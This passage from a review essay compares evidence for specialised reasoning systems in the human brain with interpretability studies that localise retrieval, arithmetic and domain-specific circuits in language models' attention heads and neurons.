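|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.74 (made-up words) | +1.55 (sentences) |
| Number rules | 0.14 (applying a known rule) | +0.26 (discovering the rule) |
| Syllogisms | 1.94 (easy) | −0.04 (hard) |
| Visual patterns | −0.22 (easy) | +0.15 (hard) |

Discovering a rule had a small but statistically significant effect, about a sixth as large as that of sentences. The effects of syllogisms and patterns were not significant.

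The syllogism row shows that the result depends heavily on which conditions are compared. The language areas respond strongly to syllogisms compared with rest, because participants have to read them. An experiment that made only this comparison would count these areas as deduction areas, even if they only handled the reading. Subtracting the response to easy syllogisms from the response to hard ones could hide a real role for language, because it would remove any contribution to drawing the conclusion that was the same in both. Testing the patients on syllogisms might have settled the matter, but they did not do that task, which is verbal. Pattern completion involves some deduction but also induction, and Kean and colleagues acknowledge the need for non-verbal tests of pure deduction.

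Other researchers have found that patients with worse language tend to do worse on some reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can easily damage both language areas and nearby areas that serve other functions, so a patient who loses one ability and keeps the other is more informative than many who lose both. They also give little weight to experiments in which a verbal task disrupts thinking. These experiments implicate language only if the verbal task disrupts thinking more than an equally difficult non-verbal task does, and many of them do not show this.

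The scans also showed that the Multiple Demand network responded more when participants were discovering a number rule than when they were applying one, and more to hard patterns than to easy ones. It did not respond more to hard syllogisms, although participants were slower and less accurate on them. This was surprising because the network is defined by its sensitivity to difficulty. A search of the whole brain found other frontal and parietal areas that did respond more to the hard syllogisms.

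Kean and colleagues described a candidate system in a 2025 preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*. They scanned each participant extensively with fMRI and identified a set of frontal areas separate from the Multiple Demand network and from the networks for language, physics and social reasoning. These areas responded to deduction, induction and visual patterns, as well as multiplication and division. On this account, the brain has a system for formal reasoning that is distinct from language and from the general response to effort.

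### Do psychological categories fit the brain at all?

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, describe three ways intelligence could be organised: as a broadly shared resource (Duncan), as specialised mechanisms (Kanwisher), or as high-dimensional codes from which the system selects what the current task requires (Stefano Fusi and colleagues). More fundamentally, some neuroscientists doubt whether the categories on the psychologists' lists are the right ones to look for.

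In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson proposed that evolution mostly builds new abilities by recombining existing circuits, a process he called neural reuse. He pooled well over a thousand imaging experiments and found that a typical region was active in tasks from most of the domains he considered, including vision, memory, language and mathematics. The domains differed mainly in which regions worked together. On this view, a single region may contribute to many abilities without being dedicated to any one of them.

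In a related argument, Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested in 2005 that naming a region in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, after any one task would mislead. The region responds when people read, and some researchers call it the visual word form area, but it also responds when people name pictures or read Braille by touch. Price and Friston suggested that it does something more abstract that all these tasks need.

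Russell Poldrack pointed out that brain activity can be weak evidence of which mental process is occurring. Suppose a region is active in 80 percent of experiments on reasoning and 40 percent of all others, and that the odds are even, before the scan, that a task involves reasoning. Seeing the region active raises the probability only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 percent. In 2010 he asked what would have happened if scientists had invented fMRI in the 1860s, when they would have used phrenology's list of mental faculties. They would have designed tasks for those faculties, compared brain activity between tasks and found active regions. So finding a region for each item on a list is weak evidence that the list is right.

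The idea of high-dimensional codes comes from recordings of single neurons. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many neurons responded to a combination, such as a particular picture under one kind of memory test. This is mixed selectivity, and a small example shows why it could be useful. Let *r* be 0 or 1 for the rule in force and *s* be 0 or 1 for the colour of a light. The animal must press a button only if *r* and *s* differ. With one neuron for *r* and one for *s*, no weighted sum separates the two cases. Add a neuron *m* that fires only when both are 1, and the sum *r* + *s* − 2*m* works:

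| *r* | *s* | *m* | *r* + *s* − 2*m* | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Neuron *m* has no natural label because it represents neither the rule nor the colour. Later cells can read out many different tasks from a population with many such neurons. Sorting that population into one group per function would not show how it works.

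### What defenders of specialisation reply

Much of Anderson's evidence came from pooled data, which can blur neighbouring areas together, as in the ten-position strip. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2025) examined the lateral prefrontal cortex, often considered a general-purpose control region, one person at a time. Patches that responded preferentially to language and Theory of Mind tasks lay next to the control areas but were separate from them. Averaging across people hides such boundaries, so some apparent reuse is an artefact. Probably not all of it is, since the physics areas also responded to a memory task.

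Poldrack's thought experiment is harder to answer, because a localizer also begins with a category supplied by the researcher. For language, functional connectivity, meaning which areas rise and fall in activity together, offers a partial answer. Kean and colleagues note that researchers can use it to recover the language network without contrasting any tasks. The network's boundary is therefore unlikely to be a product of the sentences and made-up words used in the localizer. This doesn't show what the network computes, so Price and Friston's worry about names remains.

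Mixed selectivity and specialisation are partly compatible because they concern different scales. One voxel contains a vast number of neurons, and a specialised area could consist of neurons that each respond to combinations of things within its specialty. One area can also produce different patterns of activity for different tasks. In *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain*, Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2024) found that discovering number rules and remembering locations both activated the Multiple Demand network, but the pattern of activity across its voxels was more similar between two runs of one task than between the two tasks. Whether the tasks use one system or two depends on whether "system" means a location or a pattern of activity.

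### Where logic belongs

The two camps agree more than they appear to. Anderson did not hold that every region does everything. Kean and colleagues stress that separate systems need not be encapsulated in Fodor's sense, since language must constantly exchange information with knowledge and reasoning. Evidence from patients like G.S. also makes it hard to dispute that adults can solve some abstract problems with very little language. The camps disagree about how finely reasoning itself divides and what to call the parts, and logic is the least settled case.

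Han and colleagues place logic with mathematics in the Multiple Demand network. Fedorenko co-authored that paper and the 2026 study in which hard deductions did not activate the network.

The findings on the alternative network have also changed. In the 2024 experiment, with 16 participants, 20 regions responded more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. When Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues looked for regions that did not respond to the spatial memory task, they found only two, both in the left frontal lobe. The size of the network therefore depends on how strict the criterion is, and selecting regions that do not respond to the memory task partly ensures that they look separate from the Multiple Demand network. Those two regions responded no more to rule discovery than to easy syllogisms, and the poster from the same year reported no response to arithmetic. The 2025 network responds robustly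 to induction, multiplication and division. Better data or different tasks may explain the change, but finding a network for deduction is different from finding one for formal reasoning in general.

Other methods do not settle the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, pooled 38 articles, called the earlier findings inconsistent, and identified mainly left-hemisphere areas when they compared deduction with a baseline. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, studied patients with brain lesions and identified a network on the right side instead. The baseline comparison may have detected activity from reading, which the syllogism scans suggest is possible, but that would not explain the two left frontal regions reported in 2024. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension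 shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, reported an overlap between code and logic. If code shares resources with logic and also recruits the Multiple Demand network, then either code uses two systems or logic is less separate from that network than it seemed.

This changes what counts as a match between a model and the brain. Han and colleagues' map predicts that logic and arithmetic will share neurons in a model. Kean and Boix-Adsera start from the 2025 network, which responds to multiplication in people, yet they look for a part of the model that serves logic but not arithmetic.

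## Do attention heads specialise in particular functions?

Attention heads are a natural place to look for functions in a language model because a mid-sized model has only about a thousand of them, and researchers can see which earlier tokens each one attends to. The first functions researchers matched to heads involved copying.

### Heads that copy

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention heads in different layers that complete repeated patterns. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text, and later "Ada" appears again. The first head has already added to "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came before it. The second, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next token. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, but this behaviour would count as retrieval on Ma and colleagues' list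 of eight functions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy what a question asks for. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the model writes while the head attends most strongly to that same token in the needle. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads averaged above 0.1, the cutoff for a retrieval head. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model scored below 50 percent on the needle test, while masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. The same heads scored highly before and after a model's later training, with correlations above 0.8.

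The masked models still wrote fluent sentences, but with invented facts. Wu and colleagues also tested one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on general knowledge, questions that combine several facts, and school mathematics. Masking its retrieval heads made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, but greatly reduced its performance when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it missed information in the question. An experimenter who tests mathematics only with written solutions could therefore mistake a head that copies numbers for one that calculates.

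### How *Cognitive Mirrors* assigns heads to functions

Ma and colleagues went well beyond retrieval, using the eight functions and 3,402 labelled steps of their CogQA dataset. The three annotators who checked GPT-4o's steps dropped a question if any one of them accepted fewer than 60 percent of its steps, or if at least two of them rejected the same step in more than 40 percent of cases. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, rechecked the answers, and a person settled any disagreements. The search for heads then went as follows:

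1. A model answers each step, with the earlier steps and their answers in the prompt.
2. The researchers record every head's output at up to five tokens of the answer, which o4-mini has picked as the most meaningful, and average the outputs.
3. They train a single probe on the outputs of all the heads to predict the step's label.
4. For each head and function, they multiply the head's output by the gradient of the probe's score for that function, and average over many steps.
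5. They rank the heads by this importance score and keep those above the "elbow", where the curve of scores flattens out.
6. They mask these heads by multiplying their output by a small factor such as 0.001, and compare the damage with that from masking as many random heads.

The probe predicted the right label for 75 to 85 percent of test steps, depending on the model. With eight labels this is far above chance.

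The gradient in the fourth step measures how the probe's prediction of the label would change, whereas the gradient in attribution patching measures how the model's preference for an answer would change. As with any probe, a head could score high even if the model never uses its output. Ma and colleagues also append the average output of the whole layer to each head's output, so a head may score high because of information from other heads in the layer.

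The size of each set also depends on where the researchers cut the list. In Llama-3.1-8B, cutting at the elbow gives 139 heads for inference (13.6 percent of the model's 1,024) and 59 for mathematical calculation. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the complexity of the functions. With a fixed cutoff of 0.01, however, inference has the fewest heads of the eight functions (3.42 percent, or 35 heads) and retrieval has the most (6.45 percent, or 66). The eight elbow sets add up to 828 heads, so either they overlap or they take up about four fifths of the model. Either result would be inconsistent with each function having a small, separate set of heads.

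### What masking did

Ma and colleagues report the effect of masking on CogQA as "accuracy", but they compare the model's output with its own output before masking, not with the correct answer. An answer counts as unaffected if it passes a threshold on any of three measures of similarity. A wrong answer that stays the same counts as a success, and a wrong answer that masking happens to correct counts as damage. The table gives the percentage of unaffected answers for five of the six models:

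| Model | Retrieval steps, random heads masked | Retrieval steps, retrieval heads masked | Calculation steps, random heads masked | Calculation steps, math heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.71 | 8.24 | 83.08 | 66.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.47 | 17.06 | 69.65 | 80.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.29 | 38.24 | 60.20 | 53.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 79.41 | 21.76 | 36.32 | 16.92 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 69.41 | 15.29 | 43.78 | 43.78 |

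In the sixth model, Qwen3-4B, masking retrieval heads left 64.71 percent of retrieval answers unaffected, compared with 84.71 percent when random heads were masked. Masking retrieval heads therefore affected more retrieval answers than masking random heads in every model, usually by a wide margin.

The results for calculation give little evidence of specialised heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the math heads changed fewer answers than masking random heads, and in Yi-1.5-6B it changed exactly as many. Ma and colleagues also use COMET, a learned measure from machine translation of how closely two texts match. By this measure, masking the math heads did slightly more damage than masking random ones in Llama-3.2-3B (scores of 92.01 against 94.98), but slightly less in Yi-1.5-6B.

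Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on which tokens the researchers use to identify them. When they masked the top 30 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, it made almost no difference whether they had identified the heads from the five selected tokens or from the whole answer. Masking the top 50 left about 48 percent of retrieval answers unaffected when the heads were identified from the selected tokens, but only 12 percent when they were identified from the whole answer.

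Other researchers have applied the same method to models that also process images. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) and *Attention in Space* (2026) both report small sets of important heads, and the latter found that masking them harms performance more than masking random heads. These results extend the finding to new models and tasks, but both papers choose heads in the same way as the earlier work.

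### Retrieval against recall, and the hierarchy

Ma and colleagues tested whether heads matter for one function in particular by masking retrieval heads during recall steps and recall heads during retrieval steps. Again, the figures are percentages of unaffected answers:

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
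| Random | 84.71 | 83.84 | 75.29 | 53.54 |
| Retrieval | 8.24 | 33.33 | 38.24 | 57.58 |
| Recall | 75.29 | 38.38 | 71.18 | 30.30 |

Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation. Masking its retrieval heads harmed recall no more than masking random heads did, and masking its recall heads had little effect on retrieval. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking retrieval heads changed more recall answers than masking recall heads did. The gap is small, probably five steps out of 99, since all the recall percentages are multiples of 1/99. COMET gives the expected order, with scores of 56.93 when recall heads are masked and 72.05 when retrieval heads are masked. Even if recall heads matter somewhat more, retrieval heads clearly matter a great deal for recall in this model, possibly because the model has to read the question before it can recall anything relevant to it.

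Ma and colleagues interpret these dependencies as a hierarchy in which simple functions support complex ones. They masked the heads for a simple function in Llama-3.1-8B throughout a question and fed the model's answers to early steps into later ones. Masking the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to zero on all four higher functions (calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making). Masking the heads for semantic understanding reduced accuracy less, to 93.10 percent on logical reasoning and 66.67 percent on calculation.

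A hierarchy would explain this result, since a model that never finds the $80 in the question cannot subtract 36 from it. General damage would also explain it, because a model that can no longer read its prompt will fail at any task that depends on the prompt, however its functions are organised. Ma and colleagues could separate the two explanations by masking the retrieval heads only during the early steps. If the later steps still failed, the cause would be wrong inputs. They could also mask the heads only during the later steps, with correct earlier answers in the prompt. If the later steps failed in that case, they must need these heads themselves, perhaps just to read those answers.

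### Are there heads for arithmetic?

The most striking evidence for math heads comes from a sample of 100 GSM8K mathematics problems, where Ma and colleagues did score answers for correctness. Masking math heads cut accuracy from 82 to 38 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 64 to 34 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 94 to 34 in Qwen3-8B and from 91 to 37 in Qwen3-4B. One masked model chose a sensible way to solve a pair of equations but then calculated 27 × 4 as 100. This looks like a specific failure of arithmetic, although it is a single example.

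These figures lack a random-head comparison, which matters most for Llama-3.2-3B because masking its math heads had done less harm on single steps than masking random heads. Small, unspecific damage can also add up over a long solution. If masking gave the model a 10 percent chance of going wrong at each of six steps, only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of its correct solutions would stay correct. Its accuracy would then fall from 64 percent to 34 percent, which matches the observed drop.

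Ma and colleagues also tried to improve performance by shifting the heads' outputs towards values typical of correct answers. Shifting the math heads helped models solve at most two more problems out of 100. Shifting the heads for semantic understanding worked about as well, so this experiment gives little reason to link the math heads to arithmetic. Shifting the retrieval heads worked better. It raised every model's score on 49 questions about short passages, and Qwen3-4B answered nine more correctly.

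*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a few heads matter for mathematics. Bair and colleagues switched off many random combinations of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and estimated each head's contribution with a regression that favours few nonzero effects. Zeroing as few as five heads reduced performance on the target ability by up to 60 percent and largely spared unrelated tasks. Heads they found with 100 GSM8K problems also mattered on a separate arithmetic dataset. However, the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept a task's heads and removed most of the others. They also found "universal heads" that many abilities need.

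It is less clear that these heads calculate. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports the effect of disabling each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn on two-digit problems. Only three heads lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points or more when disabled. Disabling the most important one lowered accuracy on addition from 96.8 to 42.9 percent. Like the head that carries "90" forward in the percentage question, this head may only deliver numbers to another component. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. In models good at arithmetic, attention passes information along and the feed-forward parts combine it. Models that struggle with arithmetic do not show this division of labour.

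*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examined how small models read a final answer off their written working. It attributes the damage from ablating the relevant heads to a loss of number copying rather than a general arithmetic deficit. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined cases where a model writes the wrong sign in a mathematical answer. The strongest single head had less than 7 percent of the effect of the feed-forward layers combined, and ablating it corrected none of the errors.

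Some heads may contribute to an earlier stage of solving word problems, selecting which operations to apply to the numbers. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) identifies heads for this "operation planning" and reports that ablating them made accuracy collapse. However, the random heads used for comparison came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the collapse could reflect the importance of those layers rather than of the specific heads.

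### Retrieval without copying

The best evidence for specialised retrieval heads comes from a newer method. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) had pointed out that a score based on copying could miss heads that retrieve by meaning. For example, if a text says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in Paris, a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" but make "Yuki" more likely. That head would score zero for copying because the two tokens differ.

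Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score heads by what they add to the residual stream. Their method, LOCOS, computes how much a head raises the model's score for the correct answer by attending to a given position:

contribution = attention to the position × effect on the answer of what the head reads there

In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing to "Yuki", while another gives "Eiffel Tower" only 0.08 but contributes 1.3 to "Yuki". LOCOS adds up a head's contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer whichever tokens they attend to. If a 10-token needle contributes 1.3 and the other 1,000 tokens contribute 20 in total,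 the head's score is 1.3 − 20 × 10/1,000 = 1.1.

They then ablated the top heads in six models from three families, using a form of mean ablation, on questions whose answers require understanding the needle. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest copying scores reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads had little effect. Ablating the same 50 LOCOS heads also reduced accuracy on two other tests that require combining or tracking information across a long text, from 0.55 to 0.08 on one and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the other.

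This result could be circular, since the method picks heads that push the model towards the right answer, and removing such heads is bound to hurt performance. Gema and colleagues tested this by ablating heads that support the right answer mainly by drawing on text outside the needle. Performance stayed near its normal level, so removing support for the answer isn't enough to cause the collapse.

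To test whether the heads are specific to retrieval, they gave the ablated models questions that need no supporting text: which country a city belongs to, well-known facts, and simple sums such as 47 + 23. Performance stayed near its normal level. This is a much better test of specificity than a comparison with random heads, but the retrieval questions came with 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of text and the others were short, so heads that handle long texts in general would produce the same pattern. Asking for 47 + 23 after several thousand words of irrelevant text would help to rule this out.

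Gema and colleagues also did not look for heads that are needed for recall but not for retrieval, so their result shows a dissociation in only one direction. Ma and colleagues partly fill this gap with their finding that masking recall heads in Qwen3-8B hurt recall but barely affected retrieval. The two studies used different tests and chose heads differently, so together they are suggestive but weaker evidence than a double dissociation from one experiment.

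Studies that trace retrieval to a few heads can also identify different heads, depending on the type of retrieval they test and the method they use. In five of the six models, ablating the LOCOS heads also impaired literal copying, though less than retrieval by meaning. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were the same. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified heads that control how much a model attends to relevant text, and only five of the top 20 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

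### Roles that depend on the other heads

This disagreement might come from imperfect methods, but it could also arise because several sets of heads can do the same job. Suppose two heads both bring "90" to the place where the model works out what percent 120 is of 90. Removing one head changes nothing unless the other is also removed, in which case the model gets the answer wrong. The importance of each head therefore depends on whether the other is present. Bair and colleagues assume that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, which would be false in this case.

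Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, developed a method that can detect such alternatives. They put a gate on each head, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and adjusted all the gates together to make the model better at predicting the correct text for a task. The rest of the model stayed fixed. They did this twice, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them:

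| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | Open | Open |
| Interfering (harms the task) | Closed | Closed |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed |

In the example of the two heads that bring "90", pressure to close the gates would shut one of them and leave the other open, and which one might vary from run to run. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each task on four Llama 3 models. The ranges below cover all four:

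| Task | Heads that facilitate in every run | Heads that facilitate in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Very few heads are indispensable for syntax, but most can contribute to some set of heads that handles it. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several such sets with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation could be noise in fitting the gates, but their ablations had the effects expected from the gate values.

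The figures for mathematics also differ from those in *Cognitive Mirrors*. Nam and colleagues found that, on average, 52.6 percent of heads facilitated mathematics, about twice as many as for syntax or commonsense. Ma and colleagues assigned only 5.8 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B to calculation, fewer than to any other function. At least part of this difference comes from what each study counted as mathematics. Nam and colleagues used full written solutions, which require reading, planning and mathematical notation as well as arithmetic, whereas Ma and colleagues isolated single steps.

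An attention head's effect can depend on the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head that works against the correct answer in rule-based tasks but supports it when the model has to produce antonyms.

Gating can separate some functions. Nam and colleagues trained gates to stop a model from working out a task from examples while preserving its ability to follow written instructions, and then did the reverse. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task involved singular and plural nouns, gates that disabled instruction-following cut accuracy on the instruction version from 98 percent to zero, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92 percent. The separation was less clean in the other direction, because gates that disabled learning from examples also cut accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21 percent. Psychologists'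 lists don't have separate entries for learning a task from examples and following an instruction, but the evidence for separating these two is better than the evidence for most functions the lists do separate.

### Which functions have good evidence

The strongest evidence for specialisation concerns heads that retrieve information from the text. It comes from several methods and model families, with controls for random heads, recall and arithmetic. It suggests that a group of heads performs retrieval together, though exactly which heads belong to the group is uncertain. Factual recall heads separate cleanly from retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In Yi-1.5-6B, disabling the recall heads damaged recall less than disabling random heads did (41.41 against 38.38 percent unaffected).

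There is good evidence that some attention heads are necessary for arithmetic, but they may mainly pass numbers to other components. Studying heads alone cannot show whether a model has a separate mechanism for calculation.

The evidence for heads specific to inference, logical reasoning or decision-making is weak. Masking decision-making heads in Llama-3.1-8B left 4.55 percent of answers unaffected, against 90.91 percent for random heads, but these percentages imply a test of about 22 steps. Masking logical-reasoning heads had a large effect in the same model, but in Qwen3-8B it did slightly less damage than masking random heads. Ma and colleagues also found that the heads for reasoning, inference and decision-making had similar importance rankings, and they did not test whether masking one set leaves the other two functions intact. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical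 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes specialised heads in logic problems, but these heads gather information within a statement, pass it on and fetch truth values. These functions are closer to retrieval than to deduction, which suggests that heads may specialise more clearly in moving information than in reasoning.

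## Do different domains of reasoning use different neurons?

If attention heads mostly move information, then calculating or inferring may depend more on the feed-forward parts of a model. A mid-sized model has over a million neurons in these parts, too many to study one at a time, so researchers compare sets of neurons to see whether two tasks depend on the same set. Some of the first attempts used the functional localizer, a method from neuroscience.

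### Localizers for language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, as researchers do with volunteers in brain scanners. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. They picked the units whose activity differed most reliably between the sentences and the made-up words.

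In ten of the models, they set the top 1 percent of the language units to zero. Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but one damaged model, Mistral-7B, wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Zeroing the same number of random units mostly left the sentence unchanged. Removing as few as 0.125 percent of the language units lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing random units made little difference.

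The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units in only three of the ten models with a localizer for the brain's Multiple Demand network, and in only four with one for its Theory of Mind network.

Even the language result is hard to interpret, because a model that writes "foolfoolfool" would fail any test. Hanna and colleagues object that some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and that zeroing such units breaks a model regardless of their function. A localizer that selects units with large differences could easily pick them. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a t-test, which divides the difference by the spread, so a large scale alone should not put a unit at the top. This answers only part of the objection, because zeroing any outliers that were selected would still do great damage.

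Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the reasoning experiments in 11 language models and five models that also process images. They used 20 of the belief and photograph stories from the brain experiments to find "social" units, and compared hard with easy arithmetic to find "mathematical" units. Zeroing the most responsive 1 percent of units did no more damage than zeroing random units. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the *least* responsive units did the most damage. On all three tests of reasoning about beliefs, zeroing the "mathematical" units hurt performance more than zeroing the "social" ones.

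The stimuli were few and narrow, which may explain some of this. But a localizer also selects units that respond to a contrast whether or not the output depends on them, which limits its use for finding causes. Later work therefore chose components by their estimated effect on the answer.

### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues took this approach with five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested formal competence, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested functional competence, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which box holds an apple. For each task, they used a refined form of attribution patching to estimate the importance of every connection between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A task's circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reproduced at least 85 percent of the model's performance when every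 other connection carried activity from an altered question. Circuits contained an average of 0.7 to 3 percent of a model's connections, depending on the task.

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than other pairs did, though they should have overlapped a good deal if the models had a single language system. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for a formal task and a functional one. All three are well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for two circuits that each contain 2 percent of the edges. The clearest groups were narrower than the formal and functional categories. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks about keeping track of people and objects averaged 0.27.

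In Llama-3 8B, the circuit for sums in symbols, such as "25 + 3 =", overlapped with the circuits for formal tasks about as much as the other functional circuits did, so the overlap between formal and functional tasks did not come from having to read English. The circuit for sums did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year, although both tasks involve numbers.

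Counting shared edges gives a trivial edge the same weight as a crucial one, so Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They call this cross-task faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on altered input) / (score of the intact model − score on altered input)

Suppose a model favours "are" over "is" by 0.8 after "The keys on the cabinet", and by −0.8 after "The key on the cabinet". The researchers run the first sentence, but replace the activity on every edge outside the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" with activity from the second sentence. If the preference for "are" is then −0.64, faithfulness is (−0.64 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.1, which means the pronoun circuit contains a little of what the model uses for verb agreement.

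The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between a formal and a functional task, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Most circuits could hardly do any other task. Still, when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, one cluster contained all five formal tasks and no functional ones. They got the same result when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with the individual numbers that components output.

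This evidence therefore suggests that circuits for language tasks differ somewhat from circuits for other tasks, though more in their abilities than in which parts they contain. It is weak evidence about divisions within reasoning, because the functional tasks included no social or physical reasoning and only one or two tasks of most other kinds.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues designed their August 2026 experiment to find such divisions. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains, following the four brain networks described earlier:

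- Language (8 tasks): mostly grammatical agreement, plus category names and plurals of invented words.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks): nine on arithmetic and equations, four on logic, and seven on code, sorting and number sequences.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks): for example, whether a rubber duck floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks): for example, how Ali feels after winning a competition.

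Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, changing "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost the competition" changes the answer from "joyful" to "sad". The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama). Han and colleagues used a task with a given model only if the model answered both questions correctly in at least 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25 percent of pairs.

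They then scored every feed-forward neuron by attribution patching, kept the top 0.1 percent for each task, and compared the sets. Jaccard overlap averaged 12.9 percent for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for pairs in different domains. This pattern was largely consistent across models. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.70, which means that two models would rank two task pairs in the same order of overlap about 85 percent of the time.

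When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, the groups came close to matching the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Han and colleagues chose the number of groups, so this result is better evidence for the boundaries between the domains than for there being exactly four.

They tested causation by counterfactual ablation of one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The domains differ considerably:

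| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop on other domains' tasks (points) | Drop when other domains' neurons are ablated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

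The headline averages mostly describe formal reasoning. The 20 formal tasks form 190 pairs and the other three domains form 100 in total, so about two thirds of the same-domain comparisons are between formal tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Eight of the formal tasks are also close variants of each other, made by combining addition or multiplication, two or three numbers, and digits or words. "132 − 129 =" shares neurons with the same kind of problem in words, which is good evidence of a component that works across formats but weaker evidence that formal reasoning as a whole is a single component.

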